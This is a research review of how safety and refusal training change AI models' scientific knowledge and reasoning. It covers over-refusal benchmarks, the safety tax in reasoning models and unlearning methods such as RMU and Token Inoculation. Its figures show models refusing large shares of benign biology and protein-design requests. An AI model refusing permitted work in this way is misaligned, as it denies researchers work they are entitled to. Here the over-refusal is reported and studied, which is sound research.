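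Agents also have more opportunities to fail than chatbots, because a refusal at any step may lose the whole task. If a safeguard has a 5% chance of stopping each step of a ten-step analysis, and the steps are independent, the analysis finishes only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Refusals also vary by task. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the Claude models that refused about half of the fragment design task never refused the robot task.

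Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain. It refused 91.5% of RefusalBench's benign prompts, but on BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and hardly any harmless ones. It would be strange for a model to answer most questions about dangerous biology but refuse to design a drug that binds a human protein. Kimi may be extremely prone to refusing protein design, but more probably something between Weidener's team and the model, such as a filter at the company hosting it, refused the prompts. Neither team reports having checked. Until someone repeats the test through another host, the 91.5% figure is weak evidence about Kimi itself.

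### Refusals that change within weeks

Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on July 2, 2026, five to seven weeks after the original tests, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

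For all four, scores on the harmless prompts changed by about two points at most. The team takes Gemini's change as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful.

None of Gemini's refusals came from the API in May, but almost all did by July. Google had evidently added an external safeguard, so Gemini's 28-point rise is not evidence about whether stricter models know less. The benefit to users is also less clear than the results on harmless prompts suggest. The new refusals were spread across the dangerous and dual-use themes, so some must have blocked research questions that SecureBio itself would like verified scientists to be able to ask.

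Successive releases in one family can also differ sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused almost exactly the same RefusalBench prompts. Opus 4.7 added 23 prompts to the list and dropped none. Of these, 21 were benign, which raised the refusal rate on benign prompts from 33% to 77%. Refusals of dual-use prompts could not increase, because the earlier models already refused them all. Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression. Opus 4.8 refused 57% of benign prompts, although the team had replaced two of its three judge models by then. The same pattern is milder on BioTIER, where Opus 4.7 answered fewer harmless prompts than either Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

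Changing a model's instructions can change its refusal rate even more than a new release does. Weidener and colleagues tested 36 of their prompts while varying only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Amazon's Nova Pro refused almost nothing under ordinary instructions, but it refused 87% when told to decline anything that might help with biological harm and to refuse when in doubt. Its knowledge of proteins was the same throughout. The refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 varied by less than seven points across all the versions, as one would expect if a filter outside the model were responsible for most refusals. Oddly, Sonnet 4.6 refused more benign prompts, 62% against 42%, when the instructions described the user as a credentialed researcher.

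### What reaches the user

All three benchmarks concern expressed knowledge. Most models refuse almost none of the questions that BioTIER defines as harmless biology, but the strictest Claude models refuse up to a quarter. On RefusalBench, those Claude models refuse between a third and three-quarters of protein-design requests. A biologist who hands whole tasks to an agent may lose from a few percent to most of the work, depending on the model and the software around it.

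None of the benchmarks measures retained knowledge. BioTIER's judges check whether a reply contains the requested substance, not whether it is correct, so a model that invents an answer scores as well as one that knows it. Wintermute and colleagues likewise count an attempt as an acceptance, whether or not it is correct. RefusalBench records partial answers separately, but these are ambiguous too. Nine models often gave partial answers to the dual-use prompts, and only 32% of those answers cited safety or biosecurity. In the rest, the model may have lacked information or ability.

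On the Red-Team tasks, knowing more biology can make a model refuse more. An agent that fails to recognise a hazardous protein from its sequence will carry out the task, so its low refusal rate will partly reflect ignorance. Wintermute and colleagues explored this by asking agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. But in one of these runs GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the Routine tasks, so it may have flagged more tasks without getting better at telling hazardous ones from safe ones. These figures rest on small samples because the filters had blocked so many attempts.

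A model's refusal can reveal little about what it knows. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick gave several models one research question, about how a soap-like plant compound helps laboratories clear human DNA out of patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Opus 5, scored 75% and four open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%. Opus 5.5 displays a notice to users attributing its caution to safeguards that Anthropic strengthened because the model is more capable.

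The scores are not a reliable ranking of the models. They come from one question, and Quick, who wrote it, was the only grader. DeepSeek's model scored 60% at one effort setting and 85% at a higher one, a wider gap than that between Opus 5 and the best open models. The models could also search for papers and read them, so the scores reflect research skill as much as stored knowledge. Constantinides also describes Claude's refusals as erratic. In a single week, Opus refused a test prompt about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

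These refusal rates are informative about knowledge only when compared with test scores. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of RefusalBench's benign prompts, yet when SecureBio tested pre-release versions with OpenAI's biology filter off, they outscored the human experts on its knowledge tests. LatchBio looked at both refusals and ability in Grok 4.6. It found no mistaken refusals, and on its other biology benchmarks Grok 4.6 performed about as well as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is more relevant than Gemini's because Grok 4.6's safeguards, unlike those of the other models LatchBio analysed, work mainly through the model's own behaviour and not through a filter. But only a comparison with Grok 4.6 as it was before xAI trained it to refuse could show whether that training reduced its knowledge.

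## Reasoning models before and after safety training

Outside researchers can test how safety training affects an open model by downloading its weights, adding the training, and giving the model the same exam before and after. Several teams have done this with reasoning models. In one experiment, ten minutes of refusal training lowered a model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, by 23 points. The model may have lost some scientific knowledge, stopped reasoning through problems, or started refusing exam questions.

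### The alignment tax before reasoning models

Researchers first called such losses the alignment tax. Alignment here means making a model behave as its developers intend, which includes being helpful and honest as well as refusing harmful requests.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether alignment reduces ability in Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. They placed a 4,600-word prompt before each test, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. They also fine-tuned models to behave as if the prompt were there. On two programming tests, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion weights better. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse. The result is weak evidence about refusal training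 because the models were not trained to refuse anything, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how a model's other abilities changed during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a grader that has learned human preferences. They used an open model with 3 billion weights and a dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless replies. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the grader picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model trained on those answers. As the grader's scores rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its accuracy on common-sense questions, some of them from school science, rose at first and then fell.

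The best remedy they found was also the simplest, averaging the model's weights from before and after the training. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports that averaging during training works even better. Both papers treat the tax as forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. These results are evidence that training for approval can erode abilities, but they come mainly from small models and everyday language tasks.

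OpenAI found no overall loss in a far larger model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. Individual scores moved in both directions, with a US chemistry olympiad paper rising from 51.7% to 63.3% and SAT math falling from 91.4% to 86.2%. Advanced Placement Biology fell from 98.3% to 96.7%, a difference of one question out of 60.

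This is evidence against a large general loss of ability from safety training in commercial models. However, it predates reasoning models. It also excludes written answers, because OpenAI thought the trained model's skill at following instructions would give it an unfair advantage on them. Some losses may occur outside exams. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model becomes worse at handling a multi-turn conversation about a logic puzzle.

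### Ten minutes of refusal training

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that developers build reasoning models by training ordinary chat models further, without changing their structure. The extra training raises scores on hard problems but can also weaken the refusals the chat model had learned. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability models lose when safety training restores those refusals.

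The experiments used three open reasoning models with 32 billion weights each, called s1.1, LIMO and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, all built from the same Qwen chat model. Each model trained for five passes over 1,000 examples of harmful requests and refusals. The examples came in two versions. In DirectRefusal, the model's written reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about why the request is harmful and then declines. On eight high-end processors, training took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain.

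To measure harmfulness, Huang and colleagues gave the models 1,000 harmful prompts and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. These are the results for s1.1.

| Version | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| s1.1, before safety training | 58.6% | 91.6% | 40.0% | 60.4% |
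| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 48.8% | 13.3% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.0% | 30.8% |

The other two models followed a similar pattern on GPQA.

| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

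Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. LIMO doesn't quite fit that description, because training it on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by eight points without making it safer.

### Lost science or lost reasoning?

MATH500 and AIME require little factual knowledge, so a lower score there mostly means the model reasons worse or less. GPQA requires both reasoning and knowledge of physics, chemistry and biology. The s1.1 model learned to reason from about a thousand worked examples, which can't have taught it much science, yet it scored 18 points higher on GPQA than the Qwen chat model. Almost all of that gain must come from better use of knowledge that Qwen already had. Safety training could therefore lower a model's GPQA score by 18 points without removing any of its scientific knowledge.

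DirectRefusal lowered s1.1's score by 23 points, leaving it five points below Qwen. That gap is ten questions out of 198, and chance could easily produce it. The DeepSeek model ended with the same score as Qwen, and LIMO ended five to six points below it. The models may have lost a little scientific knowledge, but most of the drop seems to come from their return to answering without long reasoning.

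Some of the drop may come from refusals. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller version of s1.1, with 7 billion weights, on the same DirectRefusal data. They tested it on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The model answered all of the harmless prompts before the training and only half of them afterwards. GPQA contains many chemistry and biology questions that could also trigger refusals and lower the raw score.

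The strongest evidence that a low score can reflect something other than a lack of knowledge comes from MMLU-Pro, an exam of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Most questions have ten options, so guessing yields about 10%. After Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on a safety dataset called R1-ACT, it scored 4.3%. Because this is worse than guessing, the model must often have failed to give a usable answer, whether because it refused, ran past its limit of 5,000 tokens (fragments of text) or ignored the answer format. Its score before safety training, 28.7%, was also an unreliable measure of knowledge. The Qwen chat model of the same size had scored 57.4%, so half of the score had already been lost during reasoning training.

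Huang and colleagues give a small example of the same ambiguity. They asked s1.1 for a Spanish swear word beginning with F, and the model worked through the candidates and gave the right one. After SafeChain training, it answered that Spanish had no direct equivalent, although its answer included a form of the right word. Huang and colleagues suspect that the training weakened the model's reasoning, but the word was evidently still in the model.

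### Why a thousand refusals could damage mathematics

DirectRefusal may teach a model to stop reasoning, because it trains the model thousands of times on examples with one sentence of reasoning and never on longer ones. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report indirect support for this in *SafeChain*. They made a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion weights skip its reasoning by filling in an empty reasoning section. Its share of safe replies on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, rose from 36.4% to 99.7% without any training. Since the weights had not changed, the model already had the ability to refuse, and long reasoning had interfered with it. Skipping the reasoning also loses its benefits on hard problems. DirectRefusal produces much the same combination of safety and weaker problem-solving, and it may do so by making the model skip its reasoning out of habit.

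Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a mismatch in style. Developers usually take safety examples from another model or from human writers, and training on such text may pull the model away from its own way of writing, including how it works through mathematics. To test this, they compared the trained model's answers to mathematics problems with the original model's. As they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples, the answers grew less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then fixed the number at 600 and had the model rewrite a growing share of the examples in its own words. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

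The trend is strong, though the numbers are noisy. Both series include a run with 600 untouched examples, and if the 16.4% belongs to that run, the same recipe gave results 13 points apart. Rewriting also replaces one fixed sentence with varied and probably longer reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a foreign style from the effect of learning to reason briefly. Another dataset, STAR-1, already contains reasoned refusals. Training on it lowered the model's scores on four tests by an average of 17.1 points, and rewriting it recovered only 3.4 of those points, so style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

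The order of training may also matter. Huang and colleagues did safety training last, with no science or mathematics in that stage to keep those skills in use. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on safety and reasoning problems together, then repeated the training without the reasoning problems. Leaving them out lowered the model's score on MATH-500 from 93.1% to 90.6% and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 33.7% to 30.1%. These losses are much smaller than the 43 points s1.1 lost on MATH-500 after DirectRefusal, so order can explain only a small part of the damage.

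### SafeChain's gains on some tests

Jiang and colleagues had reported earlier that safety training could leave reasoning intact and even improve it. They took 50,000 prompts, half from harmful categories and half from harmless ones, and had a DeepSeek reasoning model answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if a safety filter passed all five answers, then picked one of the five at random. The resulting 40,000 examples make up the SafeChain dataset, which they used to train two DeepSeek reasoning models.

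| Test | 7B model before | 7B model after | 8B model before | 8B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0% | 79.5% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 83.6% | 86.6% | 83.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 39.0% | 63.4% | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38.9% | 49.7% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3% | 39.6% | 40.4% | 40.5% |
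| Safe replies on StrongReject | 36.4% | 53.4% | 46.6% | 62.3% |

The largest gains are doubtful. AIME has only 30 questions, and one model went from 5 right to 13 while the other went from 12 to 10. On HumanEval, the 7B model's starting score of 39.0% is suspiciously low, since Sun and colleagues measured 89.6% for the same model before any safety training. Its 24-point gain probably came from fixing a problem in the first test, such as a setting that garbled the code. Results from a comparison dataset support this. It contained the same prompts with safe answers from the older GPT-3.5 model, which wrote no long reasoning. Training on it raised the HumanEval score almost as much, to 62.2%, but lowered LiveCodeBench from 39.3% to 14.5%.

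In Jiang and colleagues' tests, SafeChain training did little harm to the models' mathematics and programming. Huang and colleagues' results conflict with this less than they first seem to. Their SafeChain sample had 1,000 examples, all harmful prompts, so their models never practised answering a harmless question. Their DeepSeek model, whose reasoning came from the same source as SafeChain's, answered only two fewer of the 198 GPQA questions correctly. SafeChain also improved safety much less than the GPT-3.5 answers did, raising the 7B model's safe replies to 53.4% compared with 95.2%. Jiang and colleagues did not test scientific knowledge, so their results don't show whether SafeChain training affects it.

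### What newer methods recover

Xie and colleagues based a training method on their explanation. They ask the model to restate the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words, discard restatements that ramble or comment on the task, and then train as before. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 on DirectRefusal data. The average also includes GSM8K.

| Version | GPQA | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro | Average of four tests | Safe replies |
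|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 39.9% | 81.4% | 28.7% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Original examples | 25.8% | 10.2% | 11.5% | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Rewritten examples | 37.9% | 65.6% | 20.1% | 48.7% | 96.3% |

The rewritten examples recovered about three-quarters of the average loss and most of the loss on GPQA, a science test. They helped less on GPQA at 32 billion weights, where the score fell from 60.1% to 35.4% after training on the original examples and to 47.0% after training on the rewritten ones.

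Xie and colleagues also trained the smaller model with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. After training on the rewritten examples, 98.7% of the model's replies were safe, and its average over the four tests was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's 57.8%. The comparison run with the original examples is less useful because its safety scores are identical to the untrained model's on three tests, which suggests that the training had little effect.

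Models need very little training to learn to refuse. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised safe replies from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised them to 98.2%. Xie and colleagues infer that safety training mainly activates what the model has already learned, which fits the experiment with the empty reasoning section. It seems unlikely that a behaviour ten examples can activate would require the model to lose much of its scientific knowledge. Teaching a model which prompts to refuse is harder, and the models trained on ten examples answered only 30% to 52% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

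Sun and colleagues use reinforcement learning, the method that commercial developers rely on, and they define the tax exactly. If *J* is a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, then

tax = max(0, *J* before safety training − *J* after safety training).

Their method mixes safety prompts with problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. At each step they work out one direction in which to adjust the weights for safety, *s*, and one for reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their product *s* · *r* is negative, they remove the conflicting part of *s*:

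corrected *s* = *s* − (*s* · *r* / |*r*|²) *r*.

In an invented example with two weights, *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, and the corrected *s* is (0, 4), which still improves safety but no longer works against reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining tax is then limited to small effects that depend on the size of the steps. However, the correction protects only the kinds of problem in the mix, so a specialised area of virology that no training problem covers would get no direct protection.

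The method raised average safety scores from 44.0% to 92.8% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 65.8% to 94.3% for one with 14 billion. Average ability hardly changed. The 14-billion model's average over five tests rose from 73.4% to 73.8%, so its tax is zero by the definition above. But its score on MMLU, the only knowledge exam among the five, fell from 67.7% to 64.6%, and a tax calculated on that exam alone would be three points. If Sun and colleagues ran the whole exam, which has more than 12,000 questions, that drop is too large to be due to chance. MMLU scores also fell by 1.4 points in their smallest model and by 1.3 points in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, but rose by 1.8 points in the 7-billion model.

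The method also raised the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the 7-billion-parameter model refused from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22.3%. The ability scores in the main results appear to come from the version trained without those prompts, because its safety scores match the ones reported there. That version would often be less useful than its MMLU score suggests.

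### From small open models to the largest commercial ones

A loss as large as the one in s1.1 is unlikely in a leading commercial model. Huang and colleagues trained on refusals alone, with no data that exercised the model's other skills, and they caution that their findings may not extend to reinforcement learning. When Sun and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe replies, their models lost an average of three to four points at 7 billion weights and about one point at 14 billion. Commercial developers also mix many kinds of training. OpenAI, for instance, rewarded GPT-5 for helpfulness and safety together, so a model that stopped thinking would lose reward.

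Size probably also helps a model keep its reasoning ability, though the evidence is rough. Xie and colleagues found that after the same DirectRefusal training, MATH500 accuracy fell from 81.4% to 10.2% in the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 and from 92.6% to 74.4% in the 32-billion-parameter version. But Huang and colleagues measured 48.8% for the larger model after nominally the same training. That 26-point gap is too large to support a precise forecast for a model with hundreds of billions more parameters.

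The damage is a more practical concern for anyone who downloads an open reasoning model and trains it on a thousand refusals. For the largest models, the results closest to real-world safety training are DeepSeek-R1's loss of 1.3 points on MMLU and GPT-4's unchanged exam average. Both are compatible with a small loss of knowledge, but the exams are too easy to show whether that loss is in specialist biology and chemistry. None of these teams trained a model to refuse questions about hazardous biology and then tested it on the same biology, as researchers have done with Qwen, Llama and Phi models.

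## Refusal training and knowledge removal compared in Qwen, Llama and Phi models

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, applied different treatments to copies of five finished chat models, meant to stop them answering questions about hazardous biology. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, Llama 3.1-8B, and Microsoft's Phi-4-14B. All copies of a model started from the same weights. For the main comparison, the team trained each copy three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

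Plain refusal training cut scores on hazardous biology almost to zero and also removed much of the score on harmless biology, but most of that loss seems to come from the models refusing to answer. Unlearning often lowered scores less, but the unlearned models gave wrong answers where the refusal-trained models had refused.

### The treatments

For plain refusal training, Lee and colleagues used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected as material to unlearn. Lee's team paired between 250 and 2,000 of these questions with refusals and added 7,089 harmless examples of general chat, common-sense questions and school science.

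Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same question, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. In this experiment, the preferred reply was always a refusal.

Lee and colleagues also ran two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on all five models.

Their own method, Token Inoculation, keeps the hazardous knowledge and ties it to an invented marker. They scored each sentence in the hazardous papers by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine, and put the marker before the 40.5% that leaned most towards manipulation. They then continued pretraining each model on 5,000 of these papers and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the harmless examples and on hazardous questions, training it to answer the hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was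 absent. Users never get the marker, so in ordinary use the model refuses hazardous questions.

### Safety, utility and selectivity

Lee and colleagues measure safety as the share of the original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions that is gone. Utility is the share of the original accuracy on MMLU's virology questions that remains. SU-F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

SU-F1 = 2 × safety × utility / (safety + utility).

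Token Inoculation lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 79.2% to 17.9% and on virology from 53.6% to 48.2%. This gives a safety score of 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.774, a utility score of 48.2/53.6 = 0.899, and an SU-F1 of 0.83.

SU-F1 favours refusal over ignorance. A model that has lost all its hazardous knowledge but still picks an option will get about 25% by guessing, so its safety value can't exceed 1 − 25/79.2 = 0.68. Even if it kept all its virology knowledge, its SU-F1 would be 0.81, slightly below Token Inoculation's score. A model that refuses can score below 25% and so get a higher safety value.

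SU-F1 also can't tell a refusal from a mistake. For that, Lee and colleagues use refusal selectivity:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on ordinary questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions).

Selectivity is 0 for a model that refuses hazardous and virology questions equally often, and 1 for a model that refuses only the hazardous ones. In a test with written answers, the refusal-trained Qwen2.5-14B refused 94.7% of the hazardous questions and 48.2% of the virology questions, for a selectivity of 0.49. The Token Inoculation model refused 87.9% and 30.1%, for a selectivity of 0.66.

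### Results by family

Each cell below gives accuracy on WMDP biology, then a general score that averages MMLU's biology, virology and non-science questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original | Plain refusal | DPO | RMU | Token Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 / 63.9 | 5.0 / 42.2 | 28.9 / 46.4 | 28.0 / 56.0 | 17.4 / 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 / 75.8 | 1.8 / 42.1 | 54.8 / 66.9 | 33.5 / 69.0 | 26.4 / 71.0 |
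| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2 / 79.7 | 1.9 / 47.9 | 37.5 / 44.9 | 22.9 / 72.7 | 17.9 / 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.8 / 71.9 | 5.8 / 42.4 | 59.7 / 65.0 | 37.0 / 51.6 | 30.2 / 56.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8 / 73.2 | 7.5 / 59.5 | 57.2 / 76.0 | 29.7 / 52.0 | 22.1 / 74.1 |

In all three families, plain refusal training reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to below 8%. It also lowered the general score in each family, by 14 points for Phi and 34 for Qwen2.5-7B. The published averages imply that Qwen2.5-7B kept at least 11% of its virology accuracy, Qwen2.5-14B at least 27%, Llama at least 33%, Qwen2.5-1.5B at least 41% and Phi at least 66%.

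Phi lost the least from refusal training and the most from RMU, which lowered its general score by 21 points. RMU lowered Llama's score by 20 points and the Qwen models' scores by 7 or 8. The order of fragility among the families therefore depends on the method. The abstract's figures for Token Inoculation (hazardous accuracy near 18% and 93% of general ability kept) are for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama and the smallest Qwen model kept only 78% of their general score.

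The differences between model families in the refusal results are uncertain. After refusal training, Qwen2.5-14B's SU-F1 averaged 0.42 across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The same paper elsewhere reports 0.64 for nominally the same treatment.

Lee and colleagues break the scores down by subject and model family only for Token Inoculation, in a separate test that used the ordinary chat format. Refusal rates after treatment are in brackets.

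| Subject | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 79.2 → 10.1 (86.3) | 69.8 → 17.6 (78.1) | 75.8 → 9.9 (85.0) |
| Virology | 53.6 → 45.2 (25.3) | 46.4 → 38.6 (24.7) | 48.8 → 42.8 (15.7) |
| General biology | 89.6 → 66.4 (20.4) | 77.3 → 66.5 (19.6) | 85.5 → 73.7 (13.1) |
| Non-science subjects | 79.4 → 89.2 (0.1) | 66.2 → 66.5 (0.5) | 70.2 → 88.3 (0.0) |

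Refusals spread into virology and general biology at similar rates across the model families but did not reach subjects such as history and law. Non-science scores rose by 10 points for Qwen and 18 for Phi. The fine-tuning used school science and common-sense questions, which are unlikely to have taught the models non-science subjects. It more probably taught them to answer in the expected format. If so, the original scores understate what the models knew, and the measured loss in biology may be smaller than the real loss.

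### Why the refusals spread

Virology questions closely resemble hazardous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how repeated training on pairs of harmful prompts and refusals carries over to any prompt the model represents similarly. In its experiments, safety training made Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models refuse more than 20% of prompts that only sounded harmful. Partway through training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had about a 10% chance of refusing an ordinary prompt.

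The harmless examples used in refusal training also affect how much a model over-refuses. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models trained on refusals and generic harmless instructions over-refused heavily, but using harmless examples with the same trigger words as the harmful ones reduced this. Lee and colleagues' harmless biology examples included nothing more advanced than school science, so their refusal training included no answers to expert questions about viruses. When the team repeated the Token Inoculation experiment on cybersecurity, they added almost 3,000 harmless security questions because the models would otherwise have been likely to over-refuse. A commercial developer that does the same for biology should see less spread than the table suggests.

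### Did the models forget, or refuse?

In the multiple-choice tests, the model writes a short reply, and a program searches it for 16 phrases such as "I'm sorry". If the program finds one, it counts the reply as a refusal. Otherwise it looks for a letter from A to D near the start. Refusals count as wrong answers, and the accuracies above are not adjusted for them. Guessing would give 25%, so a refusal-trained model's score of 1.9% clearly reflects more than a lack of knowledge.

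Lee and colleagues also removed the answer options and had Qwen2.5-14B write its own answers, which a language model labeled correct, refused or incorrect. They ran this test once per treatment.

| Treatment | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: wrong | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Plain refusal | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
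| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | 24.7% | 0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0% | 97.5% | 5.4% | 0% |

The refusal-trained model got 21.7% of the virology questions right and refused 48.2%. Its refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions it answered, is 42%, above the untreated model's 34.3%. Depending on how many of the refused questions it could have got right, its full score could be anywhere from 21.7% to 69.9%. It would have matched the untreated model by getting only 26% of them right, so these figures don't show that it lost any virology knowledge.

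After RMU, the model answered all 166 virology questions and got 24.7% right, 16 fewer correct answers than before, so refusals can't explain any of the drop. Yet RMU and plain refusal training have almost identical SU-F1 scores on this test, 0.759 and 0.760.

Wrong answers can still be harmful. Three language models checked every reply to the hazardous questions for practical detail. The share of replies flagged by at least one of them was 13.8% for RMU and 16.9% for NPO, compared with 3.5% for plain refusal training and 6.9% for Token Inoculation. The models did not check accuracy, so some of the flagged replies would have been useless to anyone who followed them.

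Token Inoculation also makes it possible to estimate the number that ordinary exams never reveal, a model's accuracy on the questions it refuses. With the marker supplied, Qwen2.5-14B refused nothing in the chat-format test and scored 80.4% on WMDP biology and 53.6% on virology, compared with 79.2% and 53.6% originally. Without it, the model got 45.2% of the virology questions right and refused 25.3%. If the marker didn't change the answers it already gave, its accuracy on the refused questions was

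(53.6 − 45.2) / 25.3 = 33%,

against 61% on the ones it answered. Its refusal-corrected score would therefore overstate its virology by about seven points. For Phi the bias goes the other way, with about 65% on the refused questions and 51% on the rest. These estimates rest on only 42 refused questions for Qwen and 26 for Phi.

### How unlearning works

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Lee and colleagues found that it either destroyed all of Qwen2.5-14B's knowledge or did nothing, depending on the step size. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler, related method that treats the hazardous text as the dispreferred reply in a preference pair.

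RMU alters the model's activations, and it goes back to the 2024 method of Li and colleagues. They compared a model's activations for a prompt calling it a novice in some hazardous field with those for a prompt calling it an expert. The difference is a direction, *h*, pointing from expert to novice. If *A* stands for the activations at one layer, training then minimises

|*A*new(hazardous text) − (*A*old(hazardous text) + *c* × *h*)|² + *α* × |*A*new(harmless text) − *A*old(harmless text)|².

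The first part pushes the model towards the novice when it reads hazardous text, with *c* setting how far. The second part preserves the model's other knowledge, and *α* sets how strongly. On Yi-34B, which is larger than the Zephyr model also tested, the method lowered the WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 30.9% and the MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%.

Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology texts for the second part but used Wikipedia instead, because texts too similar to the hazardous papers let the model relearn what it was meant to lose. Using Wikipedia did little to protect the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The researchers did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

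### Damage close to the target

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, used a simple linear model to explain why removing one example increases error on similar ones. If gradient ascent removes an example, the extra error on another example grows with the square of the similarity between the two. An example with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one therefore has nine times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.3. In their experiments on image classifiers, deleting one handwritten digit did more harm to performance on digits that the network represented similarly. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern in language models.

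Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how much unlearning a set of passages damages a model's other knowledge. They built 100 sets of Wikipedia passages on ten topics and had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn each set in turn. After gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 points on the target passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic and 2.9 points on unrelated topics. An indirect measure, based on the probability the model assigned to each text, showed the same order of damage on average in both model families and with two other unlearning methods.

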